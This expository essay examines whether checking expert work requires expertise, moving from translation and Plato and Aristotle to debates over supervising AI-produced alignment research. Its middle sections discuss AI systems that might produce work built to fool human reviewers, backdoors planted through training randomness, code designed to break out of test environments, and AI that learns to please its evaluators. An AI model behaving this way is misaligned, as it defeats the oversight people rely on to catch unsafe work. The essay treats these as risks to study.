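# Whether verifying expert work requires the verifier's level of expertise

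## What it means to verify expert work

Verifying expert work means deciding whether work that took special skill to produce is correct. A patient does this when accepting a diagnosis, as does a company when it installs software someone else wrote, or an editor when publishing a proof. Very often the person deciding could not have done the work. By the fourth century BC, philosophers were arguing about how much of the expert's skill that person needs, and the question has since come up in complexity theory, economics and the study of science. It matters in AI safety because people may soon depend on research done by AI systems more capable than they are. Some researchers are reassured by the idea that checking work is easier than producing it, which the alignment researcher Jan Leike has defended as a general rule. Much of the disagreement over that rule comes from people meaning different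 things by "checking" and "easier".

Suppose a British company's lawyers draft a contract with a Japanese manufacturer in English, and a translator puts it into Japanese, which nobody at the company can read. The translator is the *producer*, the person or system that does the work to be checked. The *verifier* is the person, group or program that decides whether the translation is correct. A second legal translator who works in the same two languages would be a *peer*, a verifier who could have produced work of the same kind and level. The company's director would be an *outsider*, a verifier who could not have produced such work.

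*Soundness* means that a check rejects wrong work, always or with a stated high probability. *Completeness* means that it accepts correct work, provided the producer has presented the work properly. A good check needs both, because the director could get perfect soundness by refusing every translation, and perfect completeness by signing all of them.

### Three tasks inside one check

To decide whether the Japanese contract is right, somebody has to know the standard, which here is roughly that each party should owe the same things under both versions. Somebody has to recognise whether the text meets that standard. Somebody also has to notice omissions, which is a separate task because nothing on the page shows where the translator skipped a sentence.

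The translation industry already gives these jobs to different people. In *ISO standards and working processes at the United Nations language services* (2017), María Barros, a senior reviser at the UN, compared the organisation's practice with ISO 17100, the international standard for translation services. Under that standard a reviser sets the translation beside the original and compares the two. The reviser must have every competence that the standard demands of a translator, including command of both languages and knowledge of the subject, and must also have experience of translating or revising in the field. So for this check the industry asks for a peer, and if anything a senior one. Domain review works differently: a specialist in the subject reads the translation alone, without looking at the original. (At the UN this is rare, and Barros found that senior revisers do it when it happens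 at all.)

A Japanese commercial lawyer with no English could carry out the domain review of the parts contract. The lawyer would see that a penalty clause made no legal sense, but not that the translator had turned "may" into "shall", since both make sense. The lawyer might notice that the termination clause was missing, because contracts of this type normally have one, and the director, who knows no Japanese, could find the same gap by counting the numbered clauses. Only the reviser would find an exception dropped from the middle of clause 14.

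Plato's *Laws*, which R. G. Bury translated in 1926, draws a similar division. The main speaker, an unnamed Athenian, holds that a judge of a picture or a song needs to know what the original is, whether the copy is correct, and how well the artist has made it. He supports the first requirement by arguing that someone who did not know which animal a picture showed could not say whether its parts were right in number and order. Similarly, someone who does not know which clauses ought to be there will not notice that one is missing. The Athenian adds that a poet has to know harmony and rhythm but not whether the thing represented is noble, while the judges must know all of it. On that view, a verifier can need knowledge that the producer lacks, which complicates the idea that expertise is a single scale.

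Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, lists what a reader must do to find out whether a scientific paper is reliable: identify its central claims, locate the evidence for each, check that the evidence supports them, judge whether the methods suit the question, and recover the assumptions the argument depends on, including unstated ones. The last task is probably the hardest. A mechanical check of the text won't reveal unstated assumptions, so the reader has to know the field well enough to see where the argument needs one.

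### Easier in what sense

A check can be easier than the original work because it takes less effort, less skill, or less information. People confuse these three reasons, which leads to many mistakes.

Suppose the translator spends four working days deciding how to render one awkward term from insurance law, and the reviser confirms in twenty minutes that the choice is right. The check took about a hundredth of the time, but it still needed someone who knows insurance law in two languages, so its speed doesn't help a company without such a person. Other checks need less expertise from the person making them but more labour. The director could hire a second translator, who has never seen the original, to put the Japanese back into English, and then compare the two English texts line by line. The director needs no Japanese for this, but it takes about as much labour as the first translation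 did and relies on another expert, who may smooth over the error that matters.

Producers can also reduce the skill a verifier needs by putting more effort into laying out their work. Ma observes that an author works out the structure of an argument once, whereas every later reader has to reconstruct it from the prose. As a remedy, Ma points to formal mathematics, where people break a long theorem into a graph of short claims so that even non-expert mathematicians can help verify them. Ma grants that dividing the argument well still takes expert judgement.

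Information is what the verifier needs to have. The domain reviewer needs one text and the reviser needs two, but sometimes two are not enough. In May 1889, Italy and the Ethiopian emperor Menelik II signed the Treaty of Wuchale in Italian and Amharic. In the Amharic version of Article 17, the emperor could use the Italian government to deal with other powers. In the Italian version, he consented to use it. Italy read this as an obligation, so it told the rest of Europe that Ethiopia was its protectorate. Any fluent reader of both languages could have seen that the versions differed, but would have had to know what the negotiators had said to each other to tell which was wrong. According to Giglio (1964), in *Article 17 of the Treaty of Uccialli*, Menelik had refused an obligation, he and the Italian envoy Pietro Antonelli had agreed on an option, and only the Amharic text recorded their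 agreement correctly.

### Honest mistakes and adversarial producers

Historians have not settled whether the Italian wording was an accident. In Giglio's account, Antonelli simply gave more weight to spoken understandings than to written ones, and kept the draft he had brought from Rome. An article from the University of Warwick treats the wording as deliberate. A review in *Thought Provokers* of Sven Rubenson's book on the treaty calls the matter unresolved, with accusations on both sides, but finds that the evidence leans towards intent. If the wording was deliberate, Antonelli was an *adversarial producer*, someone who tries to get wrong work accepted rather than someone who makes mistakes.

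The translator's motive matters little if the reviser compares every word, but it matters a great deal if the check is less thorough. Suppose the parts contract has a hundred clauses and the company pays a reviser to check ten of them at random. If the translator carelessly got twenty clauses wrong, the sample will include at least one of them about nine times in ten. If the translator deliberately changed one clause and translated the rest honestly, the sample will include that clause only one time in ten. A translator who knows in advance which ten clauses the reviser will read can change a different one and never be caught. A detection rate measured on ordinary errors is therefore rather weak evidence of soundness against an adversary, who will choose an error that the check misses. To be sound in the strict sense, a procedure has to hold up against every piece of wrong work, including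 work designed to get past it.

The producer's reassurance is also less reliable. The signatories at Wuchale affirmed in the treaty that its two versions agreed perfectly. Menelik learned only later, through correspondence with Queen Victoria, that they did not. The dispute led to the Italian invasion of 1895 and Italy's defeat at Adwa in 1896.

Many people produce work that looks better than it is without trying to deceive anyone. Ma argues that this group has grown. Writing a plausible paper used to take expertise and months of labour, which kept out much unreliable work. AI systems have reduced the effort of writing a paper far more than the effort of checking one. A verifier who relies on surface signs of competence is therefore likely to misjudge work even if every author means well.

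### The claim in three strengths

The thesis that verifying expert work requires expertise comes in versions of very different strength:

1. The verifier must match the producer. Only a peer can tell whether the work is correct.
2. The verifier must have some expertise in the subject, but less than the producer.
3. The verifier needs no expertise in the subject, given the right aids.

Strictly, the last of these denies the thesis and depends almost entirely on "the right aids". In 1897 Menelik made another treaty, with Britain, in English and Amharic. He and the British envoy agreed that a French translation both sides had accepted as adequate would settle any apparent difference between the two texts. Neither party then had to master the other's language. Someone still had to read French, but each side could presumably find its own reader.

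The answer can differ between kinds of work. A person could consistently hold the first version for medicine and the third for arithmetic, and the oldest texts on the question suggest different answers for different crafts.

### Plato's doctor

In Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927), Socrates and Critias try to define temperance. Critias proposes that it is a "science of science", a knowledge of what one knows and does not know. Someone who had it could also tell what other people know, and so could give each matter to a person who understands it. A household or city run that way would live without error.

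Socrates argues that people can identify experts only in their own craft. Sciences differ by subject, and the subject of medicine is health and disease. Anyone testing a doctor as a doctor must therefore ask whether what the doctor says about health and disease is true and whether what the doctor does about them is right. Nobody can judge either without knowing medicine. Someone with only the general science of science might establish that a man has some kind of knowledge, but not that it is knowledge of medicine. Such a person could not tell a real doctor from one who does not know the art but "pretends or thinks he does", a phrase that covers both the adversary and the honest bungler.

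This is the first version of the thesis, and Socrates reaches it through several assumptions. He assumes that the only way to test a doctor is to assess medical statements and acts directly, which leaves out whether the patients get better and what other doctors say. He treats medical knowledge as something a person either has or lacks. His examiner also works alone, without instruments or a second doctor for comparison. Without these assumptions the conclusion no longer follows, though it may still be true of some work. His point about general cleverness holds up best, because a clever person who knows nothing about disease has very little to go on when a doctor talks about it. Socrates suggests a little later that the science of science might help people examine others more reliably in subjects they have learned themselves, which makes it a supplement to expertise rather than a replacement.

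### Aristotle's house and feast

In the third book of the *Politics*, Aristotle asks whether ordinary citizens should elect magistrates and call them to account. He first gives an argument against this, in terms close to Plato's, that the person fit to judge a cure is the one who could have brought it about, so physicians should answer to physicians and everybody else to their own peers. He almost immediately loosens this requirement into the second version, which counts the intelligent man who has studied the art as a physician and grants such people the power of judging "quite as much as" the professors.

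Aristotle's *On the Parts of Animals* describes more fully what such a person can do. An educated hearer can judge whether a lecturer's method is good or bad, apart from whether the statements are true. Aristotle's example is a lecturer on zoology who takes the species one at a time. The hearer can see, without special knowledge of any of the species, that the lecturer will have to repeat the same remarks about sleep and breathing for the horse, the dog and the man. This ability is limited, since a well-organised lecture can be full of falsehoods.

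Aristotle has two further replies on behalf of the citizens. One is that the many may judge well together even where each judges poorly alone, as some people understand one part of a piece of music and some another. This works only if their partial judgements cover the whole and can be combined, and Aristotle doubts that it holds for every body of men. The other reply, which comes closest to the third version, is that in some arts the maker is neither the only judge nor the best one. The master of a house judges it better than the builder, the pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and the guest judges a feast better than the cook.

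Plato makes much the same point as Aristotle. In the *Republic* (trans. Paul Shorey, 1930s), Socrates says that a flute player knows which flutes are good and tells the maker, who has to take the player's word. The flute player and the pilot each have an expertise of their own, different from the maker's. Of all these judges, only the householder and the guest judge from ordinary experience.

Aristotle limits the argument to arts whose products people can recognise without having the art. A feast meets this condition because the standard is the guest's own enjoyment, which the guest can judge the same evening. The occupant of a house can judge much of it, including the draughts and the awkward stairs, but not a beam that will give way in thirty years. In Plato's example of the doctor, the standard belongs to the craft itself, because judging whether a statement about a disease is true requires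 medical knowledge. Both arguments can therefore be right about their own examples. They conflict over work where it is unclear who the user is, or whether use would ever expose a fault.

The translated contract is work of that sort. The Japanese manufacturer uses the translation but may never have studied the English, and the British director knows what the company meant but cannot read the translation it signed. If no dispute arises, neither may ever learn whether the translator did the job well. Economists call this kind of service a credence good, because the buyer cannot judge its quality even after receiving it.

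## The argument that checking is easier than producing

In 2022, Jan Leike, who was then working on alignment at OpenAI, wanted AI systems to do most alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. His post *Alignment MVP* proposed a "minimal viable product", a system aligned and capable enough to help people make progress on alignment, even though it would not solve the problem once and for all. People would then judge the system's research instead of doing their own. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he wrote that his main reason for thinking they could do this was that evaluation is easier than generation.

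The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In most fields, people can evaluate work more easily than they can produce it.
2. Alignment research is probably like those fields.
3. So an AI system can produce the research while people evaluate it, and they can discard whatever they cannot evaluate rigorously.
4. When the work becomes too hard for people to evaluate alone, AI systems can help them. With that help they keep their advantage over a producer about as capable as their assistants.

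Leike supports the first step with examples from formal problems, games, consumer products, jobs and academic research. He presents them as strong evidence for the second step, not as proof. He doesn't say whether "easier" means requiring less skill or only less effort, and his examples differ on this. Only the examples in which the verifier has less skill than the producer help people who want to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

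### Spectators, shoppers and managers

Most computer scientists believe that, for some formal problems, a computer can check a proposed answer much faster than it can find one. This comparison is meaningful only if the problem is stated exactly, which people can rarely do for a diagnosis or a contract.

Games offer a clearer case of outsiders judging experts. Leike argues that any sport worth watching must let most of the audience see who won, who is ahead and which moves are impressive, and must also be hard enough that the best players stand out. Spectators of the strategy game StarCraft can compare the players' armies and economies, and chess spectators can count the pieces. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he added that if spectators could not judge play, there would be no professional athletes, because nobody would know whether they were any good.

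Most spectators could not play near the level of the players they watch, so they are judging with less skill. But some of what they judge is very easy. Anyone can see who won from the scoreboard, because the rules define winning. Telling who is ahead during a game takes more knowledge, and Leike grants that a chess position can be difficult to evaluate. A beginner who counts pieces will mistake a brilliant sacrifice for a blunder until the game is nearly over. Popular sports are also selected for being easy to follow, since a sport that audiences couldn't follow would never have become popular, but no similar selection removes research topics that outsiders can't follow.

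Shoppers, who are also outsiders, can compare two smartphones, including how pleasant each is to hold and how long the battery lasts, without knowing how to build one. Leike contrasts this with nutritional supplements, which often lack the advertised amount of the active ingredient or contain contaminants. Detecting these problems requires expensive laboratory equipment, so buyers can only take the pills and see how they feel, and the market fills with poor products. The difference seems to be that a phone's owner experiences most of what matters about it, as Aristotle's guest does with the feast.

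John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks that people judge even ordinary goods badly. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he lists things in his house, including his keyboard, water bottle, desk and refrigerator. He expects that if he researched one at random thoroughly, he would usually find a fault that made his life worse and that he would have paid to avoid. In the comments, he describes a desk and chair that hold the neck at an awkward angle. The person adjusts without noticing, and the neck hurts much later, when the cause is not obvious. Since buyers don't know to look for the fault, manufacturers gain little by fixing it. Wentworth concludes that people can easily outsource the properties they can check, but usually can't check all the properties they care about.

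One reader replied that finding out whether a chair is comfortable is still easier than making one. Another complained that Wentworth was attacking the claim that checking is *easy*, when the disputed claim was that it is *easier* than producing. They are surely right about furniture, since the owner of a mediocre chair is better off than someone who has to build one. But a buyer can tolerate a hidden fault in a chair, which is not true of everything people buy.

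The example of jobs concerns the effort of evaluation rather than the skill it requires. Leike points out that it would be impractical for a company to spend as long evaluating an employee's work as the employee spends doing it. If managers learned nothing from quicker evaluations, promotions and firings would be random, and companies that skipped the evaluations would outcompete the rest. This is a reasonable argument that evaluations provide some information. But many managers used to do the job they now supervise, so it is little evidence that people without that experience could evaluate the work. Managers also see months of work and need only a rough ranking of employees, which can be useful to the company even if they cannot tell whether any particular report is correct.

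### Two committees at NeurIPS

For academic research, Leike uses figures from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews of three hours each take 12. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers tested their reviewing by sending about a tenth of the submissions to two committees that worked separately. The committees still agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, which Leike calls "an incredibly high agreement rate".

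It is less impressive than it sounds, because both committees rejected most papers. The 77% corresponds to the 2021 experiment, in which the acceptance rate was about 23%. Two committees choosing by lottery at that rate would both accept 5% of papers (0.23 × 0.23) and both reject 59% (0.77 × 0.77), so they would agree about 65% of the time. For every thousand papers, in round figures, the comparison comes out like this:

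| Decision | Two lotteries | Two committees |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 53 | 115 |
| One accepts, the other rejects | 354 | 230 |
| Both reject | 593 | 655 |

The usual correction for chance divides the agreement above what a lottery would give by the maximum possible agreement above that level. This gives (0.77 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646), or about 0.35, where 0 is a lottery and 1 is perfect agreement. In 2014 the committees disagreed on about 26% of papers at an acceptance rate of about 22.5%, which gives roughly 0.26.

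In 2021 each committee accepted about 230 of every thousand papers, and the other committee rejected half of those. In 2014 the share was about 57%. If the committees had chosen at random, it would have been 77%, so the reviewers were responding to something in the papers. Still, an accepted paper had about an even chance of being rejected if the conference had run its process again.

Leike also says that the reviewers agreed much more often than the people OpenAI paid to judge its models' answers, who agreed 70 to 80% of the time. If those people were choosing the better of two answers, guessing would have produced 50% agreement. Their score after correcting for chance would then be between 0.4 and 0.6, which is higher than the reviewers' score. Leike also reports that the committees agreed 94% of the time on accepting papers rated highly enough for a talk, but he doesn't explain what the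 percentage is a share of. If it is a share of all papers, chance alone could produce it, because two committees that each picked 3% of papers at random for talks would make the same decision on 94% of all papers.

None of this measures whether the accepted papers were correct. Reviewers also judge whether a paper is new and interesting, so two committees may disagree about a paper even if both think its mathematics is right. They may also agree because both missed the same mistake. Leike accordingly limits his conclusion to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

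More importantly, the reviewers are peers who write the same kind of papers, so the experiments show that a check can take about an eightieth of the effort and still provide some information, but not that it can take less skill. Leike writes that non-experts typically have to decide which research to fund, that funding agencies have few tools for telling good research from bad, and that a lot of low-quality work gets money. Researchers have also learned to inflate the citation and publication counts that these non-experts rely on. His academic example therefore modestly supports the claim that checking takes less effort than producing and, if anything, counts against the claim that it takes less skill.

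### When producing is easier

Leike names several tasks for which his principle fails. People find it easier to sign their name than to decide whether a squiggle is somebody's signature. Anyone with the right software can encrypt a picture of a dog, or put it through a hash function, which turns a file into a short string that nobody can feasibly turn back into the file. Someone who sees only the result cannot tell that it came from a picture of a dog.

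To check the picture, the verifier needs more information rather than more skill. If the producer supplies the encryption key, or the original picture, the verifier can repeat the operation and compare the results. Extra information that lets a verifier confirm an answer by a short, fixed procedure is called a *certificate*. So a task can be nearly impossible or quite easy to check, depending on what the producer provides.

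Adversarial producers are a bigger problem for Leike's plan, because his producer is an AI system that people do not yet trust. He accepts that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. Programs that play Go better than any human can still lose to simple tricks, so great skill at a task does not protect a judge against someone looking for weaknesses. His hypothetical example from alignment research is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Someone can plant one in an AI model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who has never heard of this attack could read every line of the training code and miss it.

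Leike also worries about code that is unsafe to run before it has been checked. Programmers normally find out whether software works by running it, which is an *outcome test*, a check on what the work does when used, regardless of how it was produced. If the code might contain something designed to break out of its test environment, a careful verifier has to read it first. Leike suspects that rewriting the code from scratch could then be easier than finding a hidden flaw. He cites Rice's theorem, from computability theory, which implies that no general procedure can decide for every possible program whether it will behave in a given way. The theorem applies to arbitrary programs, so a verifier can partly avoid the problem by insisting on code in a form that is easy to check. Only someone who could have written the code can rewrite it, so Leike's fallback in this case requires a verifier with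 the producer's level of expertise.

Leike's general answer is to discard work that people can't check. He imagines a system that has a reliable "intuition" that some large number is prime and writes code that depends on this, but can't give any evidence for it. The verifier's AI assistant points out that the evidence is missing, and the verifier discards the code, whether the system was right or was trying to sneak in a bug. This keeps the check sound but gives up some completeness. Leike thinks alignment research can accept this loss, since a system that does only this work need not compete in a market against less careful ones. But the remedy depends on verifiers knowing when they have failed to evaluate something, and the reviewer in the backdoor example would have approved the code without realizing they had missed anything.

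### Between mathematics and pure judgement

Before Leike published the full argument, commenters disputed its second step on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, the forum post that linked to his proposal. Wentworth objected that selecting research proposals that look promising to a human reviewer also selects for proposals that fool the reviewer. This is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes a worse guide once people optimise for it. He thought evaluation is not easier than generation when this is the main problem.

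Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has long studied how people could supervise more capable systems, replied that whether checking is easier depends on the field. In mathematics, recognising a good result is far easier than finding one, and he thinks the same is true in physics and computer science, even when nobody has written down a formal statement. In other fields everything depends on complicated judgements, and evaluation isn't much easier than production. Alignment seemed to him "somewhere in the middle", though he was unsure and thought that strands of the research differed a lot.

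Wentworth agreed that fields differ, and argued that evaluation is easy in parts of mathematics and physics because people there have found precise formulations of the things they care about. He said that even within physics it stops being easy where no such formulation exists, and that alignment has none yet for its central concepts. Christiano did not accept that this explains when checking is easier than producing. He said that people can also recognise a good formulation more easily than they can invent one, and that recognising something can take work and still be easier than producing it.

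Wentworth then argued that only an exponentially small fraction of the possible ten-page documents that a reviewer would consider good alignment proposals should actually be good, because being good is a further and complicated condition. Another commenter had made the same point with invented numbers. If 2^200 possible texts look promising and 2^100 of those are correct, a promising text chosen at random has about a one in 10^30 chance of being correct. The commenter thought that giving reviewers more time would reduce the number of texts that could persuade them, but probably not by enough.

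Christiano answered that the argument applies equally to human authors, and would imply that almost everything people write to look like good alignment work is persuasive but bad. He thought this was "kind of true and kind of not true", and was also troubled that the conclusion hardly depended on how good the reviewer was. The counting argument shows that a promising appearance is poor evidence of quality if the author aimed only for that appearance. It can't show how often real proposals are bad, because neither people nor AI systems write by picking documents at random. Christiano thought it would be more informative to imagine delegating the work to sociopathic humans. He thought they would obviously find it easier to fool the reviewer than to do good work if the evaluation was short, but that good work would quickly become easier if the evaluation was long and well-informed critics were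 pointing out holes.

Leike distinguished two claims in the thread. The stronger claim is that people can tell good alignment proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. Rejecting good ones matters less, because an AI system can always write more. He thought this claim was unlikely to be true. He was generally optimistic about the weaker claim, that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. He had some early evidence that assistance helps, since OpenAI's models had enabled people to find 50% more flaws in a fairly easy task. But the weaker claim only compares the two abilities, so a team could be much better at evaluating proposals than at writing them and still approve a disastrous one.

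### What a client has to know

Wentworth argues his side of the dispute in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). He begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that neither he nor anyone else can draw them, and the client takes this to mean that the task is possible in principle. Wentworth believes that when people outsource intellectual work they couldn't do themselves, their own ignorance is usually what limits the result. They may ask for something incoherent, misunderstand what they get, or accept work whose author has hidden the problems.

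Wentworth's example from AI is deliberately crude. Somebody asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of a plan it has just proposed. A colleague examines the model's internal processing and reports finding nothing about deception, only a prediction of what text would typically follow such a question. Their boss then trusts the answer. But a prediction of typical text is not the model's best estimate of whether people will be happy, so the answer is not evidence about the plan. Wentworth expects real failures to be subtler. He worries most that, as in this example, nobody involved would notice the failure, so nobody could correct it.

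Better tools could prevent some of these mistakes, but their designers must know which mistakes to prevent. Wentworth therefore thinks the best solution is for the client to be an expert too. He doesn't require the client to match the producer's expertise, since he expects some knowledge to be better than none and more knowledge usually to help more. His position is close to the view that a verifier needs some expertise but less than the producer has, though a verifier with little expertise may still miss most of what matters.

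A reviewer commenting on the post thought Wentworth had neglected the main source of hope, which is that people can understand an idea more easily than they can invent it. If this were mostly false, someone with a correct solution to alignment would persuade people no better than someone with a wrong one, and the reviewer did not think that was so. The reviewer also thought an AI system could learn to explain its answers in whatever way was most useful to its audience, but said that people would have to train it on questions where they could test the explanations, then trust it to explain just as honestly on alignment, where they could not.

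Wentworth replies to the readers who defended chairs that if an AI system has even one property that people must get right in order to survive but cannot check, that is enough to block the plan. He does not claim that most important properties are hard to check. The observation that checking is easier than producing does little to answer this argument. A shopper can benefit from judging most of a phone's features correctly, but someone deciding whether a powerful system is safe may have to avoid every serious mistake.

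### Experiment, formal methods, or neither

Christiano's remark that alignment lies in the middle doesn't specify which parts of it people can check. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts them in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Some work aims to improve a number, such as how well a model predicts text, and is simple to judge as long as the number measures the right thing. Ordinary science needs more judgement, because somebody has to decide whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. Carlsmith still thinks humanity has a fairly strong record of evaluating science, which he credits to testing predictions by experiment and to formal methods, meaning the kind of checking used in mathematics and logic. He notes that people have been decent at judging whether mathematics is correct even without computers.

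Carlsmith finds that fields get harder to judge as these aids become less available. Neuroscientists have limited experimental access to the brain, and economists often can't run controlled experiments. Physicists struggle to settle theoretical debates that lead to no testable prediction. The hardest work to judge is what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy, futurism and some political argument. People evaluate it by thinking and arguing about it, and never get to see the answer afterwards. He believes these fields have made progress, but their disagreements are so widespread and lasting that he considers human judgement there a weak check.

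Much alignment research consists of experiments on AI models, which Carlsmith expects people to be able to evaluate about as well as they evaluate biology or physics. Other parts are conceptual, including work on what agency is, how a future system might become dangerous, and whether the evidence as a whole shows that a system is safe. He therefore proposes automating the experimental research first and using it to improve the methods for checking the conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that building an AI system as good as top human alignment researchers would not require major conceptual advances, though getting from there to a safe superintelligence probably would.

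Carlsmith's division explains much about Leike's examples. Sports fans see the final score and phone owners use the phone, so both get feedback from the world. Leike left open how much easier evaluation is than production without such feedback. The division also shows where AI assistance may not be enough. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of ordinary online workers could evaluate a new piece of string theory, even if someone split the job into small parts and let the workers listen to AI systems debating it. Under Leike's plan, human experts would have to do something similar if the research became strongly superhuman, though Carlsmith thinks the task is much more manageable while the AI systems only match the best human researchers.

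Experimental and conceptual work are harder to separate than the scheme suggests. A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research* described a case in which two measurements seem to conflict and the researchers propose a complicated biological explanation. In fact, one measurement rested on a false assumption that the researchers never stated because they didn't realize they were making it. The commenter counts finding such errors as conceptual work and thinks that ordinary science depends on it. Ma put the same task last in the list of things a reader must do to judge a paper. If the commenter is right, experiments make alignment research easier to check only for people who can tell what the experiments measure, and some of the difficulty Carlsmith assigns to philosophy also applies to experimental work.

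### Whether human research has the same problem

In his 2022 essay, Leike responds to doubts that people can evaluate alignment research by arguing that if it is no easier to evaluate than to produce, this is bad news for human researchers too. Someone who solved the alignment problem could not convince anyone else, because others would not know whether the solution was any good. Every company developing advanced AI would then have to find its own solution. In the earlier thread, he wrote that people could still favour proposals from those who had done good work on other problems, but that this would run into the same kinds of difficulties.

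Commenters there answered that human researchers are different because, although their proposals may contain honest mistakes, people seldom choose them for looking safe while being unsafe. One commenter observed that reviewers implicitly rely on this good faith when they evaluate a colleague's proposal. Wentworth added that people who write their own proposals can partly observe the reasoning that led to them, so they can trust the process as well as the result. Carlsmith makes a similar point. Anyone who hopes that humans will solve alignment unaided must assume that humans can recognise a solution, but only one produced by other humans, whose motives they usually know something about. Research by humans could therefore succeed even if relying on AI systems would fail, because a check that is good enough for honest colleagues may not be good enough for an AI system that has learned to please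 its reviewers.

Another participant in the thread thought people would find it too easy to convince others that a proposal was worth implementing, not too hard, as Leike feared. Informal arguments with hidden flaws often persuade people, the commenter said, citing the histories of philosophy and cryptography. The commenter also asked how anyone would know when to stop looking for flaws and switch the system on. Christiano replied that people do make mistakes in cryptography, but that recognising a good encryption system is still clearly easier than inventing one, and that recognising an attack is easier than devising it.

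The commenter then asked how much effort that recognition had required. AES is an encryption standard that experts widely consider secure. The commenter guessed that designing it took perhaps a tenth of the effort that people had spent learning to tell good encryption from bad, for instance by discovering the kinds of attack a designer has to worry about. If so, the check looks easy today only because earlier cryptographers already did most of the work. The check also remains incomplete, since nobody has proved that AES is secure.

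## Problems whose answers are easy to check

The argument about AES is hard to settle because people disagree about what counts as recognising a good encryption system. Complexity theorists, who study how much computation different problems require, avoid this disagreement by writing out the checking procedure in full before they compare it with anything. Many people who believe that checking an answer is easier than producing one got the idea from the field's most famous question, whether P equals NP.

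### P, NP and certificates

In this theory, a problem is an endless supply of yes-or-no questions of the same form, such as whether a given Sudoku grid, of any size, has a solution. The size of a question, n, is its length when someone types it out. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps it takes stays below a fixed multiple of some fixed power of n, such as n³. The definitions are then:

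- A problem is in *P* if some polynomial-time algorithm answers all of its questions correctly.
- A problem is in *NP* if some polynomial-time algorithm can check its yes answers. The algorithm reads the question together with a certificate, whose length must also be polynomial in n. If the right answer is yes, at least one certificate makes the algorithm accept. If the right answer is no, the algorithm rejects every certificate.
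- A problem is in *co-NP* if some algorithm can check its no answers in the same way.

The two conditions on NP are the strictest forms of completeness and soundness. Even an adversarial producer cannot construct a certificate that gets a wrong "yes" answer accepted.

*Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) uses Sudoku as its illustration. The certificate is the completed grid. A checker confirms that the printed clues are unchanged and that each of the 9 rows, 9 columns and 9 boxes contains every digit once. Checking the rows, columns and boxes means looking at each of the 81 cells three times, or 243 looks. A larger grid with more symbols still takes three looks per cell, while the number of ways to fill the empty cells grows exponentially.

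Every problem in P is also in NP, since the checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer itself. Nobody has proved whether the reverse holds. Most computer scientists think it doesn't. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96% in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026).

He had recently lowered it from 97% to 95% because of a result about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n switches satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition mentions three switches. A fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts, and many researchers believed that no method could avoid exponential growth. OpenAI refuted that belief in October 2026. *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book* (Gasarch and Fortnow, 2026) reports that the new algorithm's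 running time grows more slowly than any exponential 2^(cn), though still faster than any power of n. One of Gasarch's reasons for believing P ≠ NP was that many people had failed to find a fast algorithm, though he granted that this isn't mathematical evidence. He had given the same reason for believing that 3-SAT requires exponential time.

### What P ≠ NP would imply about people

If P ≠ NP, no algorithm for the hardest problems in NP can answer every question correctly in polynomial time, even though a fixed procedure can confirm a yes answer that quickly. The same limit would presumably apply to human experts and AI systems if a computer could efficiently simulate their reasoning.

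A proof that P ≠ NP would have much less bearing on people's own work than they often suppose. P and NP are defined by the worst case, so an algorithm that solves nearly every instance of a problem quickly but gets stuck on a few doesn't put that problem in P. In practice, commuters solve newspaper Sudokus, and industrial software solves enormous 3-SAT instances. Fortnow wrote in November 2026 that, apart from breaking codes, he was running out of real problems that people would need P = NP to tackle. Membership in P is also a poor guide to whether a problem can be solved in practice. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as polynomial but is too slow to use, and Basu and Sabin point out that even a proof of P = NP might not give anyone a usable algorithm.

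The theory also covers only questions that can be stated exactly. A forum commenter discussing Wentworth's refrigerator example observed that choosing a refrigerator isn't a computing problem at all. The difficulty is in writing a formula for how much a shopper would like each refrigerator. If shoppers could do that, a computer could score all the refrigerators and pick the best.

Wentworth makes the most important objection to Leike's argument, which is that NP is by definition the class of problems whose yes answers are easy to check. So P ≠ NP would imply that some problems with easily checked answers are harder to solve than to check, but not that research, medicine or translation is among them.

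Someone who checks a certificate by following a fixed algorithm doesn't need to understand why the algorithm works, however brilliant the person who produced the certificate was. An outsider can therefore verify any work that comes with a certificate that can be checked this way, provided someone has established that the algorithm is sound.

### The Jacobian counterexample

The refutation of the Jacobian conjecture is a good example of an answer that is easy to check. Ludwig Kraus stated the conjecture for two variables in 1884, and Ott-Heinrich Keller stated it for any number of variables in 1939. On 19 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, refuted the conjecture with a short formula posted on the social network X. Alpöge had found the formula using the AI model Claude Fable 5.

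The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Each map has a Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches or squashes space around each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial map undoes the first.

The formula appears in an exposition by the mathematician Terence Tao (2026), *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*. With the variables renamed x, y and z, the map sends the point (x, y, z) to a new point with these coordinates:

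- First: (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- Second: y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- Third: 2x − 3x²y − x³z

At (0, 0, −1/4), both x and y are zero. The first coordinate reduces to z, which is −1/4, and the other two are 0. So this point goes to (−1/4, 0, 0).

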